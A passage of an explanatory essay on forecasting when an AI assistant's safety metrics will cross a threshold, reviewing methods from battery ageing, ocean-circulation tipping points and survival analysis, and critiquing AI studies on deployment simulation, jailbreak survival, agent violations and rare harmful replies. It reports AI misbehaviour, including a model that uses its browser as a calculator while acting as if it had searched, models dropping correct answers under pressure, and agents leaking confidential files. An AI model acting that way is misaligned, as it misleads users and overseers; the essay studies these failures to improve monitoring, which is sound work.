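Suppose the assistant's second phase begins at exactly 2.0%. Without random movement, the rate would reach 3.0% in about seven weeks if $a_2$ is 0.1 and in less than five if $a_2$ is 0.3. The first ten weeks of data contain no information about $a_2$, because the rate hasn't been above 2.0%. Shao and Wang estimate $a_2$ from the crossing times of units that have already failed, and they assume that $\theta$ is known. The company has no such crossing times and doesn't know whether a $\theta$ exists.

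A jump model adds sudden changes to gradual drift. Suppose the company updates its assistant every ten weeks on average, and one update in ten raises the rate by at least a point. The chance of such a jump in the next four weeks is about 4%, slightly more than the 3% chance of a crossing that the Wiener formula gave for the same period. The chance of a jump would be the same if the metric had been flat all year. If the company knows that an update is due in week 12, the forecast should assign the full 10% chance of a jump to that week.

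Drift can also slow and stop. A rate that rises quickly at first and levels off at 2.4% could be 1.0% in week 0, 1.65% in week 5 and 2.0% in week 10. The week-5 value is only 0.15 points above a straight line between the other two, but the rate never reaches the threshold.

When several shapes remain plausible, the forecaster can average their probabilities:

$$P(T \le t) = \sum_k w_k\,P_k(T \le t)$$

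Here $w_k$ is the weight on shape $k$ and $P_k$ is the forecast under that shape. Suppose the company gives 40% of the weight to the straight line, 30% to the exponential and 30% to the curve that levels off. Ignoring noise, the chance of a crossing is 30% by week 16 and 70% by week 20, and there is a 30% chance that the metric never crosses.

The company can update the weights as results arrive, but they will change slowly. If it starts with even odds between the line and the exponential, eleven weekly results will on average move them only to about 52 to 48 in favor of the true shape. The weights therefore depend mostly on what the company believes about the cause of the drift. For example, drift from a shift in the mix of users has a natural limit, while drift from weekly retraining on similar data may not.

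### Batteries that suddenly fade

Lithium-ion batteries are the best-studied case of a slow decline that suddenly steepens. Many cells lose capacity slowly for hundreds of charging cycles, then reach a bend that engineers call a knee and fade quickly. For these cells, a straight line fitted to the early measurements puts the end of the battery's life far too late.

Attia and colleagues (2022) review knees in battery aging and describe three ways a cell's internal condition can produce a knee. In a "snowball" trajectory, damage speeds up further damage. In a "hidden" trajectory, one part of the cell deteriorates while another part still limits the capacity, so the measured capacity doesn't show the damage until later. In a "threshold" trajectory, a steady change reaches a level that sets off a new and faster process. Some of these changes produce no electrical signal that an engineer could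 detect beforehand. The closest known parallel in AI is to the hidden trajectory, in which the small model's reasoning masked its drift until most of its training data was harmful.

A knee, where slow decline turns fast, can still be predictable. Severson, Attia and colleagues (2019), in *Data-driven prediction of battery cycle life before capacity degradation*, ran 124 commercial cells under various fast-charging schedules until they wore out, which took between 150 and 2,300 cycles. After 100 cycles, most cells had lost no capacity, and median capacity had risen by 0.2%. The change in the discharge voltage curve between cycle 10 and cycle 100 predicted how long a cell would last, with an average error of 9.1% on cells not used to fit the model. A simpler model used only the first five cycles to sort cells into short-lived and long-lived, and got 4.9% of them wrong.

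This worked mainly because the researchers had complete records of dozens of cells, from first use to failure, so the model could learn which early voltage changes preceded an early failure. The cells were also of one design, and the laboratory controlled how they were used. An AI developer has almost none of this. Its few earlier versions were each trained differently, and it will normally have repaired or replaced them before they crossed a threshold. The battery result is a good reason to look for early signals other than the metric itself, but it doesn't show that anyone could interpret them without a record of past failures.

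### Dating a collapse of the Atlantic circulation

Some climate models suggest that the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation, a system of ocean currents that carries warm water north, could suddenly collapse into a much weaker state. Climate scientists have tried to forecast when this might happen, with no past examples to learn from. *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2023) estimates a date of about 2057 from observations alone. The preprint gives a 95% interval of 2034 to 2128, and the published version gives 2025 to 2095.

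Their method uses critical slowing down. A stable system recovers from small disturbances, but the recovery gets slower as the system approaches a tipping point. Disturbances then pile up, which makes the fluctuations larger and each month's value more like the last. If $\alpha$ is the speed of recovery, $\sigma$ the size of the disturbances and $\Delta t$ the time between measurements, then near a stable state

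$$\text{variance} = \frac{\sigma^2}{2\alpha}, \qquad \text{autocorrelation} = e^{-\alpha\,\Delta t}$$

As $\alpha$ falls toward zero, the variance grows without limit and the autocorrelation approaches 1. A forecaster can repeatedly estimate $\alpha$ from the fluctuations and extrapolate its decline to the date when it would reach zero.

Continuous monitoring of the circulation began only in 2004, so Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen used sea surface temperatures in part of the North Atlantic from 1870 to 2020, after subtracting twice the global average change to remove the effect of warming. Variance and autocorrelation, measured over 50-year windows, rose above their normal range in the window centered on about 1970. The date of 2057 also depends on the assumption that the unknown force pushing the circulation toward its tipping point will grow at a constant rate.

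Even if the model is right, the warning is useful only for a limited time. With the values that Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen fitted, the rise in variance is detectable in a 50-year window from about 47 years before the tipping point. From about 16 years before it, a random disturbance is likely to tip the system before much more can be detected.

Ben-Yami and colleagues (2024) replied that the uncertainties are too large to predict a tipping time from historical data. They questioned the assumptions behind the extrapolation, whether one temperature series represents the circulation, and how gaps in the old records were filled. When they applied the same approach to other data sets and indicators, the estimated dates ranged from 2050 to 8065. The published interval is much narrower because it covers only the uncertainty within one model and one temperature series. Similarly, the range of weeks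 18 to 23 for the assistant covers only the uncertainty within one straight line.

Later work supports the critics on the date, though it doesn't show that the circulation is safe. *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse* (Lohmann, 2025) uses a simple model in which water sinks in two northern regions and the flow can stop in one before the other. The warning signals followed different trends depending on which quantity was measured, so an extrapolated date is very sensitive to that choice. The signals also could not reliably distinguish a partial collapse from a full one. *Predicting tipping points* (Lohmann, 2026) adds that forecasters cannot check the method against earlier collapses, whereas they can check forecasts of earthquakes or market crashes against past events.

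In *Anticipating AMOC transitions via deep learning*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) simulated the Atlantic overturning circulation many times under each scenario, varying only the random disturbances. When fresh water entered the ocean slowly over 10,000 years, the circulation collapsed in every run. When a smaller amount built up over 200 years, it collapsed in only 21% of runs. In a third scenario, where fresh water increased over 800 years, variance and autocorrelation could not be used to identify 200 years ahead which runs would collapse. A neural network did better, but it had learned from the complete histories of thousands of simulated collapses, and no such histories exist for the real ocean.

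Critical slowing down is an even weaker guide for a compliance rate. Nothing suggests that a model's refusals behave like a system recovering from disturbances, and most of the week-to-week variation comes from the test. The variance of that test noise doubles when the true rate rises from 1% to 2%, and a monitor that looks for rising variance would flag this increase as a warning.

### A health score for AI agents

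One company has tested forecasts on AI agents in use. *ADE-PRF* (Liu, 2026) describes a system from Shanghai Qijing Digital Technology, Liu's employer, that combines 20 signals into a health score from 0 to 100. The signals include how often an agent's tool calls succeed and how often its work passes verification. Over 15 days, the system repeatedly used three methods to forecast several agents' scores up to 24 hours ahead. Liu later compared each forecast with the actual score.

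The paper reports that 99.65% of forecasts were within ten points, but this is weak evidence of forecasting skill because the score rarely moved. In the main eight-hour test, it changed by ten points or more in only two of about 13,400 records, so a forecast of no change would have been within ten points in all the others. The table compares the average error of Liu's best method with that of this simple forecast.

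| Change in score over eight hours | Records | Liu's best method | Forecast of no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All records | 13,446 | 1.228 | 1.229 |
| Less than 2 points | 10,093 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| 2 to 5 points | 3,264 | 2.87 | 3.20 |
| 5 points or more | 88 | 5.95 | 5.87 |

Overall, the method and the forecast of no change performed almost equally well. The forecast of no change was slightly better in the 88 records with the largest changes, which Liu classes as degradation. The method was better on changes of 2 to 5 points.

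Liu argues that getting the direction right matters more, and that the best method did so 76.8% of the time. But that figure is just how often the score fell, because the method predicted a decline every time. The "degradation" group is also misnamed. The method was right about direction in 69 of the group's 88 records, so the score did not fall in the other 19.

The study also has too few real failures to test a forecast of them. The paper gives different counts of degradation events in different places: 2, 4, 9 and 51. In the clearest event, on June 19, the scores of several agents dropped at 8:31 a.m. Liu attributes the drop to the failure of an outside service that the agents shared. The worst-affected agent reached its low of 53.8 at 8:50 and had recovered by 10:10. A forecast made eight hours earlier had no decline to extrapolate, and a forecast for that afternoon would have missed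 the whole episode.

Liu's best method at eight hours had the largest average error of the three at 24 hours, 2.88 points. Its forecasts were slightly too high at eight hours and about two points too low at 24. A method chosen for its performance at one horizon may therefore be a poor choice for another.

### Early signals during training

A small experiment gives more encouraging evidence that AI systems can show warning signs before their performance drops. In *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics*, Monin (2026) trained tiny neural networks to tell low handwritten digits from high ones. Every training image had a colored pixel in one corner that revealed the answer. Some networks learned to rely on the pixel and then did badly on images without it, which are "out of distribution" (OOD), or unlike the training data.

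Monin tried to predict this failure without looking at the clean images. A simple statistical model used nine quantities from the last 100 training steps, such as the network's confidence and the size of its parameters, to estimate whether a lasting drop would begin within the next 200 steps. It was right 74% of the time on a set where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Predictions based only on how long the network had been training were also right 50% of the time.

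The recent history of the signals mattered much more than their current values. On networks that never failed, the full model raised a false alarm in 3% of the periods tested, compared with 75% to 82% for a version that used only the current values.

When Monin applied the prediction model to a different type of network, its accuracy fell to 58%. A version that used only measures of confidence lost less accuracy, going from 66% on the original type to 65% on the new one. A developer looking for early signals might therefore start with a model's outputs, which mean the same thing from one version to the next. But these were toy networks still in training, with a flaw that Monin had planted, and the prediction model again learned from networks that had already failed.

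### Forecasting across an update

Past readings can't predict a step change whose cause is new, as with the GPT-4o update, but the developer can test the new model before releasing it.

OpenAI described a way of doing this in June 2026. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, call it deployment simulation:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, with identifying details removed.
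2. Cut each one off after a user's message.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Use an AI grader to count each kind of misbehavior in the replies. The resulting rates are the forecast.
5. After release, run the same grader on real conversations and compare.

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehavior before looking at the real rates, although they had updated the method after the model's release.

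The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual test, made up of prompts that had caused trouble before, got 7 of the 13 right. The simulated conversations also looked like real use. An AI detector classified 5% of them as tests, about the same share as for real conversations, compared with at least 98.9% for standard evaluations.

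The simulation was less good at predicting the rates themselves. Williams and colleagues compared it with a forecast that every rate would stay where it had been under the previous model. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior but had no overall advantage. It was closer in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the 9 where it had changed less. Splitting the cases this way somewhat favors the simulation, because a forecast of no change is bound to have a large error when the rate has changed a lot. Still, the simulation had to get close to the new rates to do better, and large changes matter most to a company worried about a bad update.

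The forecast rates were off by a factor of about 1.75 on average across three releases. If the invented company simulated its next version and got a compliance rate of 2.0%, an error of that size could put the real rate as low as 1.1% or as high as 3.5%, which are on opposite sides of the threshold. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of about 21. It was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2.

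Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as how tools behaved. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI says it has since fixed the difference it suspects was the main cause. Other limits are harder to remove. Old conversations can't show how people will use a new feature, and a sample of a million conversations will probably miss a failure that happens once in ten million.

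The study also contains some of the best public evidence on how misbehavior rates move between releases. For a typical category, the rate varied more within the life of one model than from one model to the next, but the categories with the largest movements changed more between models. Changes to the system prompt explain an unknown part of the variation within a release, so that variation doesn't prove gradual drift, but it does mean a forecast made on release day needs updating afterward. The company could use a simulation to estimate the next version's starting rate, then fit a new trend to that version's weekly results.

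### Testing a forecasting method

A company can backtest its method on old data before relying on it. It makes a forecast from an earlier week using only the data available by then, compares the forecast with what happened, and repeats this for each following week. The later results must not influence any part of the method, including the choice of settings. Liu acknowledges that they may have done so in part of the ADE-PRF evaluation. It is safer to fix the forecasts and the scoring rule in advance, as Williams and colleagues mostly did.

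The method should compete against simple rivals. For a metric, these are a forecast of no change and a straight line. For a crossing, the rival is the long-run frequency. If a crossing follows within four weeks in only 2% of cases, a forecaster who always answers "no" will be right 98% of the time and will never give a warning. A better measure is the Brier score, the average of

$$(p - o)^2$$

where $p$ is the forecast probability and $o$ is 1 if the crossing happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 25% scores 0.06 if no crossing comes and 0.56 if one does, while a forecast of 2% scores almost zero in the first case and 0.96 in the second. The method is useful only if its average beats that of a forecaster who gives the long-run frequency every time.

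Ranges need a separate test. Over many forecasts, about 80% of the 80% ranges should contain the actual result. If the company checks them against its weekly tests, the ranges have to allow for test noise as well as uncertainty about the true rate. A short record can't confirm much, because even if 8 out of 10 independent ranges contain the result, the method's true coverage could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

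Forecasts should be scored separately at each horizon, since a method that works one week ahead may fail at four. Horizons of four and five weeks matter most for the invented company. If it requires at least five results before making a forecast, its eleven weeks of data allow six forecasts one week ahead but only three at four weeks, and those three share most of their data. It could get more forecasts by running the same backtest on other metrics and on earlier versions of the assistant. Williams and colleagues similarly pooled 20 kinds of misbehavior over three releases, which gave them 60 forecasts to check.

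## What can be forecast from records of failures?

The forecasts so far need a metric that changes gradually, but some failures give a developer nothing to measure until they happen. An assistant may run for months before it reveals someone's private data. The developer then has only a record of which systems failed and when, and how long the others have run without failing. Survival analysis estimates failure times from such records. Medical statisticians developed it to study how long patients live, and AI researchers have recently applied it to conversations, prompts and agents.

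The survival function $S(t)$ is the chance that a failure comes later than time $t$. The hazard $h(t)$ is the chance of a failure in period $t$, given that none has happened before. A system survives ten weeks only by getting through each of them, so

$$S(t) = \prod_{u=1}^{t}\bigl(1-h(u)\bigr)$$

With a hazard of 2% a week, 82% of systems survive ten weeks and 35% survive a year.

Survival, meaning no unsafe reply so far, is a stricter standard than the rate of safe replies at a given turn. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) reports that the share of safe replies fell from nearly all at the start of hostile conversations to about 45% at the eleventh turn. So at most about 45% of the conversations got through all eleven turns without an unsafe reply. The share is probably lower, because a model can give a safe reply after an unsafe one.

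### Systems that haven't failed yet

Suppose the invented company has made ten customized versions of its assistant for different clients, and watches for the first serious data leak from each. Four versions leaked, in weeks 5, 8, 12 and 16. Three have run for 20 weeks without a leak. The other three had not leaked when their clients canceled, one after week 6 and two after week 10. The six versions without a leak are censored, meaning that observation ended before the event, so the company knows only that any leak would have come later.

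The usual way to include censored cases is the Kaplan–Meier estimator (which has nothing to do with the Kaplan who tested small models with known amounts of drift):

$$\hat S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1-\frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

Here $d_i$ is the number of failures at time $t_i$ and $n_i$ is the number of systems still under observation just before it.

| Week | Versions under observation | Leaks | Estimated hazard | Estimated survival |
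|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 1 | 10% | 90% |
| 8 | 8 | 1 | 12.5% | 79% |
| 12 | 5 | 1 | 20% | 63% |
| 16 | 4 | 1 | 25% | 47% |

A canceled version counts as under observation only while the company could have seen it leak. If the company instead discarded the six censored cases, it would conclude that every version leaks by week 16. If it counted them as permanently safe, it would estimate a 60% chance of surviving 20 weeks, which is too high because the canceled versions might have leaked later. The 47% estimate is rough because it rests on only four leaks, and its 95% interval runs from about 12% to 77%.

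Dropping censored cases also distorts the average. The four leaks came after 10.25 weeks on average. We can't estimate the true average lifetime, because nobody knows when the surviving versions will leak, but the area under the survival curve gives the average number of leak-free weeks within the first 20, which is 15.3. This measure is called restricted mean survival time. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses it for the number of steps that AI agents take before an action that ends the episode.

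The answer also depends on what counts as a failure. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) applies the Kaplan–Meier formula to dialogues of up to ten turns and defines failure as the first reply that scores below 2 on a safety scale from −3 to 3. A lower cutoff would make every model appear to last longer before failing, so the paper reports the comparison at several cutoffs.

### What counts as a patient, and what counts as time

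| Event | Patient | Time | What ends the observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model abandons a correct answer | Conversation | Turns | The last scripted turn |
| A model gives an unsafe reply | Prompt | Replies sampled so far | The sampling budget |
| An agent breaks a safety rule | Task | Steps | The end of the task |
| A deployed version leaks data | Model version | Weeks or queries | Repair, replacement or the present day |

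For a deployed model, the choice between a weekly and a per-query hazard affects the forecast. If one query in a million causes a leak and clients send 100,000 queries a week, the weekly hazard is about 10%. If traffic doubles, it rises to about 18%, although the model behaves as before. A per-query hazard doesn't change with the amount of traffic, but the company needs a traffic forecast to turn queries into dates.

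Researchers can run a thousand conversations with the same model in an afternoon, but a deployed version has only one deployment history. If the assistant has gone ten weeks without a leak, its chance of a leak in any given week could still be as high as 26%, since a version with that weekly risk would have a 5% chance of lasting this long. A million queries without a leak are better evidence, and by the same standard they rule out rates above about three per million queries. But they cover only one version over one period, so they provide no information about the effects of the next update.

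The same problem makes survival analysis a poor tool for the company's original question. In week 10, the first-passage models described earlier can be fitted to eleven measurements of the compliance rate, while a survival analysis would be based on a single censored case.

### Cox and accelerated failure time models

With many histories, an analyst can ask which features go with early failure. The Cox model multiplies a shared baseline hazard $h_0(t)$ by a factor that depends on a feature $x$:

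$$h(t) = h_0(t)\,e^{\beta x}$$

If $x$ is 1 for versions that can send email and 0 for the others, and $e^\beta$ is 2, then email doubles the hazard in every week. The accelerated failure time (AFT) model changes the pace of time instead:

$$\log T = \mu + \theta x + \sigma\varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is random variation. If $e^\theta$ is 0.5, versions with email take half as long as versions without it to reach any given proportion of failures. The two models agree when the hazard is constant, because doubling a constant hazard halves the typical lifetime.

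The Cox model can estimate $\beta$ without assuming a shape for the baseline hazard. This helps when comparing versions, but the model can't forecast beyond the longest history on record because it has no baseline there. An AFT model can extrapolate further because the analyst assumes a distribution, and the forecast then depends on that choice. The Cox model also assumes that a feature multiplies the hazard by the same factor at all times. If email caused leaks only in the first few weeks, before clients learned to set permissions, a single factor would be wrong for nearly every week.

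### Mixed groups and falling hazards

A group's average hazard can fall over time even if no member gets safer. Suppose half of a company's versions have a weekly hazard of 1% and the other half 10%. The average starts at 5.5%. By week 20, most of the risky versions have failed, and the average among the survivors is about 2.2%. An analyst who saw only the average might conclude that versions become more reliable with age.

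AI researchers have run into this problem with agents. The evaluation group METR measures how an agent's success rate declines as tasks increase in length, measured by the time a human would need. Toby Ord first found that a constant hazard fitted the data well, and later concluded that the hazard falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that METR's curves can't establish whether the hazard falls, because the same curve could come from tasks of mixed difficulty, each with a constant or even a rising hazard.

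Repeated runs help separate the two explanations. In Zhao's model, if the hazard within each task is constant, two runs of a task both succeed as often as a single run of a task twice as long. If both succeed more often, the hazard rises. In one release of METR's data, Zhao found evidence of a rising average hazard for the five frontier models, but in another release the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The evidence is also limited to failures to finish a task, and unsafe behavior may follow a different pattern.

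Mixing may also explain some odd projections in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026). The study reports that agents have an average probability of 0.61 of getting through each step, and projects a success rate of 42% after eight steps and 24% after a hundred. A single agent with that probability at every step would get through eight steps only 2% of the time. The projections presumably average over agents of very different reliability, and a few excellent ones account for nearly all the success at a hundred steps. A developer with one agent needs that agent's figure, which could be far above or below the average.

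### How long a model sticks to a correct answer

*Time-To-Inconsistency* is the most complete survival analysis of language models. Nine models answered 700 questions and then faced up to eight follow-ups designed to sway them, such as misleading claims or emotional appeals. The analysis covers only conversations in which the first answer was correct, 36,951 turns in all. The event is the first wrong answer, and conversations that end without one are censored.

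The AFT models ranked conversations by risk about as well as the Cox models, but their forecasts of failure were more accurate. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, averaged around 0.18 over the eight turns, against 0.34 for the Cox models. Abrupt changes between consecutive user messages were associated with a much higher hazard of failure. The effect of these changes varied over the conversation, which violates the Cox models' assumption that effects on the hazard stay constant.

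The researchers then built an alarm from an AFT model. At each turn it computes the chance of failure within the next two turns,

$$1-\frac{S(t+2)}{S(t)}$$

and sounds if that chance exceeds a set level. In a test on 140 conversations, 88 of which failed, it gave a warning before the failure in 76% of the failing ones. Among these, half the warnings came at least two turns ahead. It also sounded in 19% of the 52 conversations that stayed correct. A simpler alarm, based only on how much the user's messages had changed, caught 62% and sounded in 32% of the safe ones.

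Two turns of warning may be plenty in a chat, where a developer can switch to a more careful model at once. But 63% of the test conversations failed, because the follow-ups were designed to make them fail. If only 1% of ordinary conversations failed and the alarm performed equally well, about 96% of its alerts would be false.

The forecasts may also be less accurate than they look. One AFT model has an error of 0.000 at turn 8, which is hardly possible for a real forecast. The AFT models use summaries of each conversation, including the total amount of change in the user's messages. If a summary covers every turn up to the failure, longer conversations will have higher totals because they are longer, and the total will reveal the failure time that the model is supposed to predict.

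The same flaw could explain the study's most surprising claim, that accumulated change protects a model. The paper cites the agreement between its Cox and AFT models as evidence that the effect isn't a statistical artifact, but the two would also agree if conversations had to survive in order to accumulate change. The paper's high-risk group, the quarter of conversations with the most accumulated change, typically failed after 4.2 turns, compared with 7.8 or more for the low-risk group. This conflicts with the protective effect, so the two findings can't both be taken at face value.

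### Counting safe replies before an unsafe one

A model gives different replies to the same prompt, so a prompt that looks harmless may produce an unsafe reply on the thousandth try. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) treats each prompt like a patient in a survival study and each reply as a unit of time. If every reply has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of being unsafe, the first unsafe reply takes 1,000 tries on average. But there is a 10% chance that it comes within about the first 105 tries, so a cautious user would rely on the lower number.

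The method predicts that kind of lower bound for a new prompt without sampling any replies to it. In outline, it works like this:

1. Train a model to predict, from the text of a prompt, how soon an unsafe reply might come.
2. Take a fresh set of prompts, and decide before sampling how many replies to draw for each.
3. Draw the replies, stopping at the first unsafe one or when the budget runs out.
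4. Estimate how often the predicted bounds were too high, and adjust them until that share is no more than 10%.

Budgets complicate the last step because a predicted bound of 500 replies can be checked only on prompts with a budget of at least that many. If one in ten prompts gets a budget that large, each of those prompts has to count ten times.

The resulting guarantee holds for any language model, even if successive replies influence each other. The researchers tested the method on simulated data and on a public set of prompts that tend to draw toxic text from Llama 3.2, and they report that its bounds were more informative than those from the alternatives. The guaranteed coverage is lower than the target to allow for limited data. With 10,000 prompts in step 4 and weights of up to 10, the formula in their theorem subtracts about 25 percentage points, so with a target of 90%, only 65%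 coverage is guaranteed. Actual coverage may well be closer to 90%.

The guarantee also applies to prompts as a group. If one prompt in 20 is dangerous, the bounds could be far too high for every dangerous prompt and the method would still meet its 90% target. The guarantee also depends on new prompts resembling the old ones and on the model staying the same, so an update would require new calibration.

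Davidov and colleagues have an advantage over monitors of deployed models because they control the censoring. They set each budget from the prompt alone and never adjust it in response to the model's outputs, so the point at which observation ends gives no information about the risk.

### Agents on the way to a violation

*SafetyDrift* models how an AI agent can reach a violation through steps that are each permissible. For example, an agent's task may require it to read a confidential file and later send an email, and the two steps together may leak the file. The researchers ran Claude Sonnet several times on each of 40 simulated office and programming tasks and collected 357 traces. They sorted every step into one of five risk levels, from safe to violated, based on the data the agent had seen, the tools it had used and whether its actions could be undone.

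They then fitted a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of moving to each level depends only on the current level. For example, at each step, an agent at the critical level has a 93% chance of staying there and a 7% chance of committing a violation. Applying these probabilities repeatedly gives the chance of a violation within any number of steps.

The paper's claim that every agent eventually commits a violation follows from how it defines these levels. An agent's exposure to data never decreases, every level has some probability of leading to a violation, and no level represents a finished task, so an agent in the model can't stop without committing a violation. If critical agents also had a 20% chance of finishing at each step, only about 26% of them would ever commit one. In the actual data, 171 of the 357 traces ended without a violation.

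The estimated chance of a violation within a limited number of steps varies widely by task. At the mild risk level, agents on communication tasks had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps. On system administration and debugging tasks, the chance was below 5% at every risk level. With all tasks combined, the mixing problem made mild risk look more dangerous than critical risk (46% against 29% within five steps), because most agents at the mild level were working on the more dangerous kinds of task.

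The headline result is an alarm that caught 36 of 38 violations in the test set, with 3.7 steps of warning on average, and sounded on 4 of 34 safe traces. An AI judge that looked at each step separately caught only 53% and raised false alarms on 38%. But the kind of task alone predicts nearly as much as the alarm does:

| Kind of task | Traces | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | 100 | 100 |
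| Data handling | 100 | 80 |
| System administration | 90 | 4 |
| Debugging | 67 | 2 |

A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling task before the agent did anything would catch 180 of the 186 violations, or 97%, and wrongly flag 20 of the 171 safe traces, or 12%. The alarm's figures are nearly the same, at 95% and 12%, so the test doesn't show that following an agent step by step improves the forecast. A fairer test would compare agents on the same kind of task and use tasks the model had never seen. The researchers split the data by trace, so most of the test tasks were probably also in the training data.

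The violation count may be too high because the labels depend mainly on which tools an agent used. An agent that removed the private details before sending an email could still be labeled as having leaked them.

### Rare failures at deployment scale

Some failures are too rare for any test to produce. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that OpenAI's deployment simulation, for example, loses resolution on sufficiently rare events. In the Anthropic study *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) look for near misses instead. A model that refuses a harmful query still had some small probability of complying. The researchers estimate this probability for every query in a small test and use the highest values to forecast the highest value in a much larger deployment.

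The forecast relies on a regularity in the extremes. If $p$ is the probability for one query, they convert it to a score $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. Among the riskiest queries, the share $G(\psi)$ that scores above $\psi$ roughly follows

$$\log G(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it. Suppose the line gives a 0.01% chance of a harmful reply for the riskiest query in 100 and 0.1% for the riskiest in 1,000. Extending it gives 0.6% for the riskiest in 10,000 and 2% for the riskiest in 100,000.

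The researchers tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, forecasting from as few as 100 queries to as many as 90,000. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth, compared with 72% across all settings. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so the forecasts outside that range were apparently off by a factor of thousands on average. Many of these errors concerned tiny probabilities, and the average absolute error was under two percentage points. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

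Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful reply in $n$ queries:

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

The chance of at least one harmful reply is one minus the survival function, with queries in place of weeks. If the average query has a one-in-100,000 chance of a harmful reply, the chance of at least one is 1% after 1,000 queries and 63% after 100,000. At 50,000 queries a week, it passes 50% in about ten days.

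The forecast describes growing exposure to a fixed risk. The model doesn't change in those ten days, so a weekly compliance rate would stay flat. Drift is a separate danger, in which the probabilities themselves rise. The researchers suggest tracking the highest probability during deployment as a measure of how close a model is to failing, and a company could refit the line each week to see whether it moves. Their experiments don't test this or include changes in what users ask.

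Later results on the method are mixed. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), estimates from 30% of a set of 7,725 harmful queries reliably predicted the worst cases in the other 70%. The test was fairly easy for two reasons. The set consisted of 309 questions in 25 wordings each, so a random split would put versions of nearly every question in both parts. The larger part was also little more than twice the size of the smaller.

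In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) got a much worse result on real user prompts marked as toxic. Their forecasts of the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word were too low for all eleven models they tried. They explain that a deployment may contain a rare kind of input that the test lacks. If one prompt in a hundred million gets past a model's safeguards, a test of a million will probably contain none, while ten billion real prompts will contain about a hundred. The line through the test's highest scores then describes the wrong kind of prompt, so fitting it more accurately wouldn't help. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model to make its worst failures more predictable. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60.

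### Linking a measured trend to an event

A developer may have both a metric and a record of failures. For example, a rising compliance rate makes a serious incident more likely but doesn't determine when it happens. Doctors face the same situation after treating prostate cancer. They measure a protein called PSA in the patient's blood every few months, and a rise suggests that the cancer may be returning.

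The obvious approach is to put the latest PSA reading into a Cox model. Parr, Hall and Porta (2022), in *Joint models for dynamic prediction in localised prostate cancer*, explain why this is inappropriate. The reading contains measurement error and natural variation, and it is a product of the disease whose course the model is supposed to predict. A joint model estimates the underlying trend and the hazard together:

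$$y(t) = m(t) + \varepsilon(t)$$

$$h(t) = h_0(t)\exp\{\gamma w + \alpha_1 m(t) + \alpha_2 m'(t)\}$$

Here $y(t)$ is the reading, $m(t)$ the true level, $m'(t)$ its slope and $w$ the patient's characteristics at the start. The coefficients $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ measure how strongly the level and the slope affect the hazard. Each new reading updates the estimated trend and the estimated chance of a recurrence.

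For the invented assistant, suppose the weekly hazard of a serious incident is 1% when the compliance rate is 1.0% and doubles with each additional percentage point. If the rate stays at 2.0%, the chance of an incident in the next four weeks is 7.8%. If the rate keeps rising from 2.0% by 0.1 points a week, the chance is 9.2%. The forecast therefore reflects some of the growing danger even if the metric doesn't reach the action threshold in that time.

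The hard part is learning how strongly the metric and the incidents are linked. The studies Parr and colleagues reviewed used records from 458 to 3,232 patients, and no developer has that many model versions. A company that sells customized assistants to hundreds of clients might come close, if it tests all the assistants in the same way and they fail for similar reasons.

### When prevention hides the event

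The Kaplan–Meier estimator and the models built on it assume that the end of observation is unrelated to the risk of failure. *A survival guide for drug survival studies in dermatology* describes a case where this assumption fails. Patients whose treatment isn't working are more likely to move to another hospital, and they are also the most likely to have soon given up the treatment if they had stayed. The patients who remain therefore make the drug look better than it is.

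A competent developer creates this problem by repairing models that look dangerous. In the example of the ten customized versions, two clients canceled after week 10. Suppose instead that the company withdrew those two versions because its staff had seen warning signs, and that both would otherwise have leaked in week 11. Survival to week 20 without intervention would then be 34%, but the estimate would still be 47% because the record would be the same.

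An analyst can try to correct for this by giving extra weight to similar versions that nobody withdrew. The correction fails if the company withdraws every version with warning signs, because no similar ones remain. The analyst also needs to know what the staff responded to. *Prediction meets causal inference* notes that this can't be confirmed from the data, only by the people who made the treatment decisions. A company could make the later analysis much easier by recording the reason for each repair at the time.

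Intervention also distorts the forecast's measured accuracy. Suppose an alarm sounds for 20 versions, ten of which would cross the threshold without repairs. The company repairs all 20 and prevents eight of the ten crossings. The record then shows two crossings after 20 alarms, so the alarm appears to be right 10% of the time instead of 50%. If the company refits its forecasting model to these data, the model will underestimate the risk of a crossing when warning signs appear.

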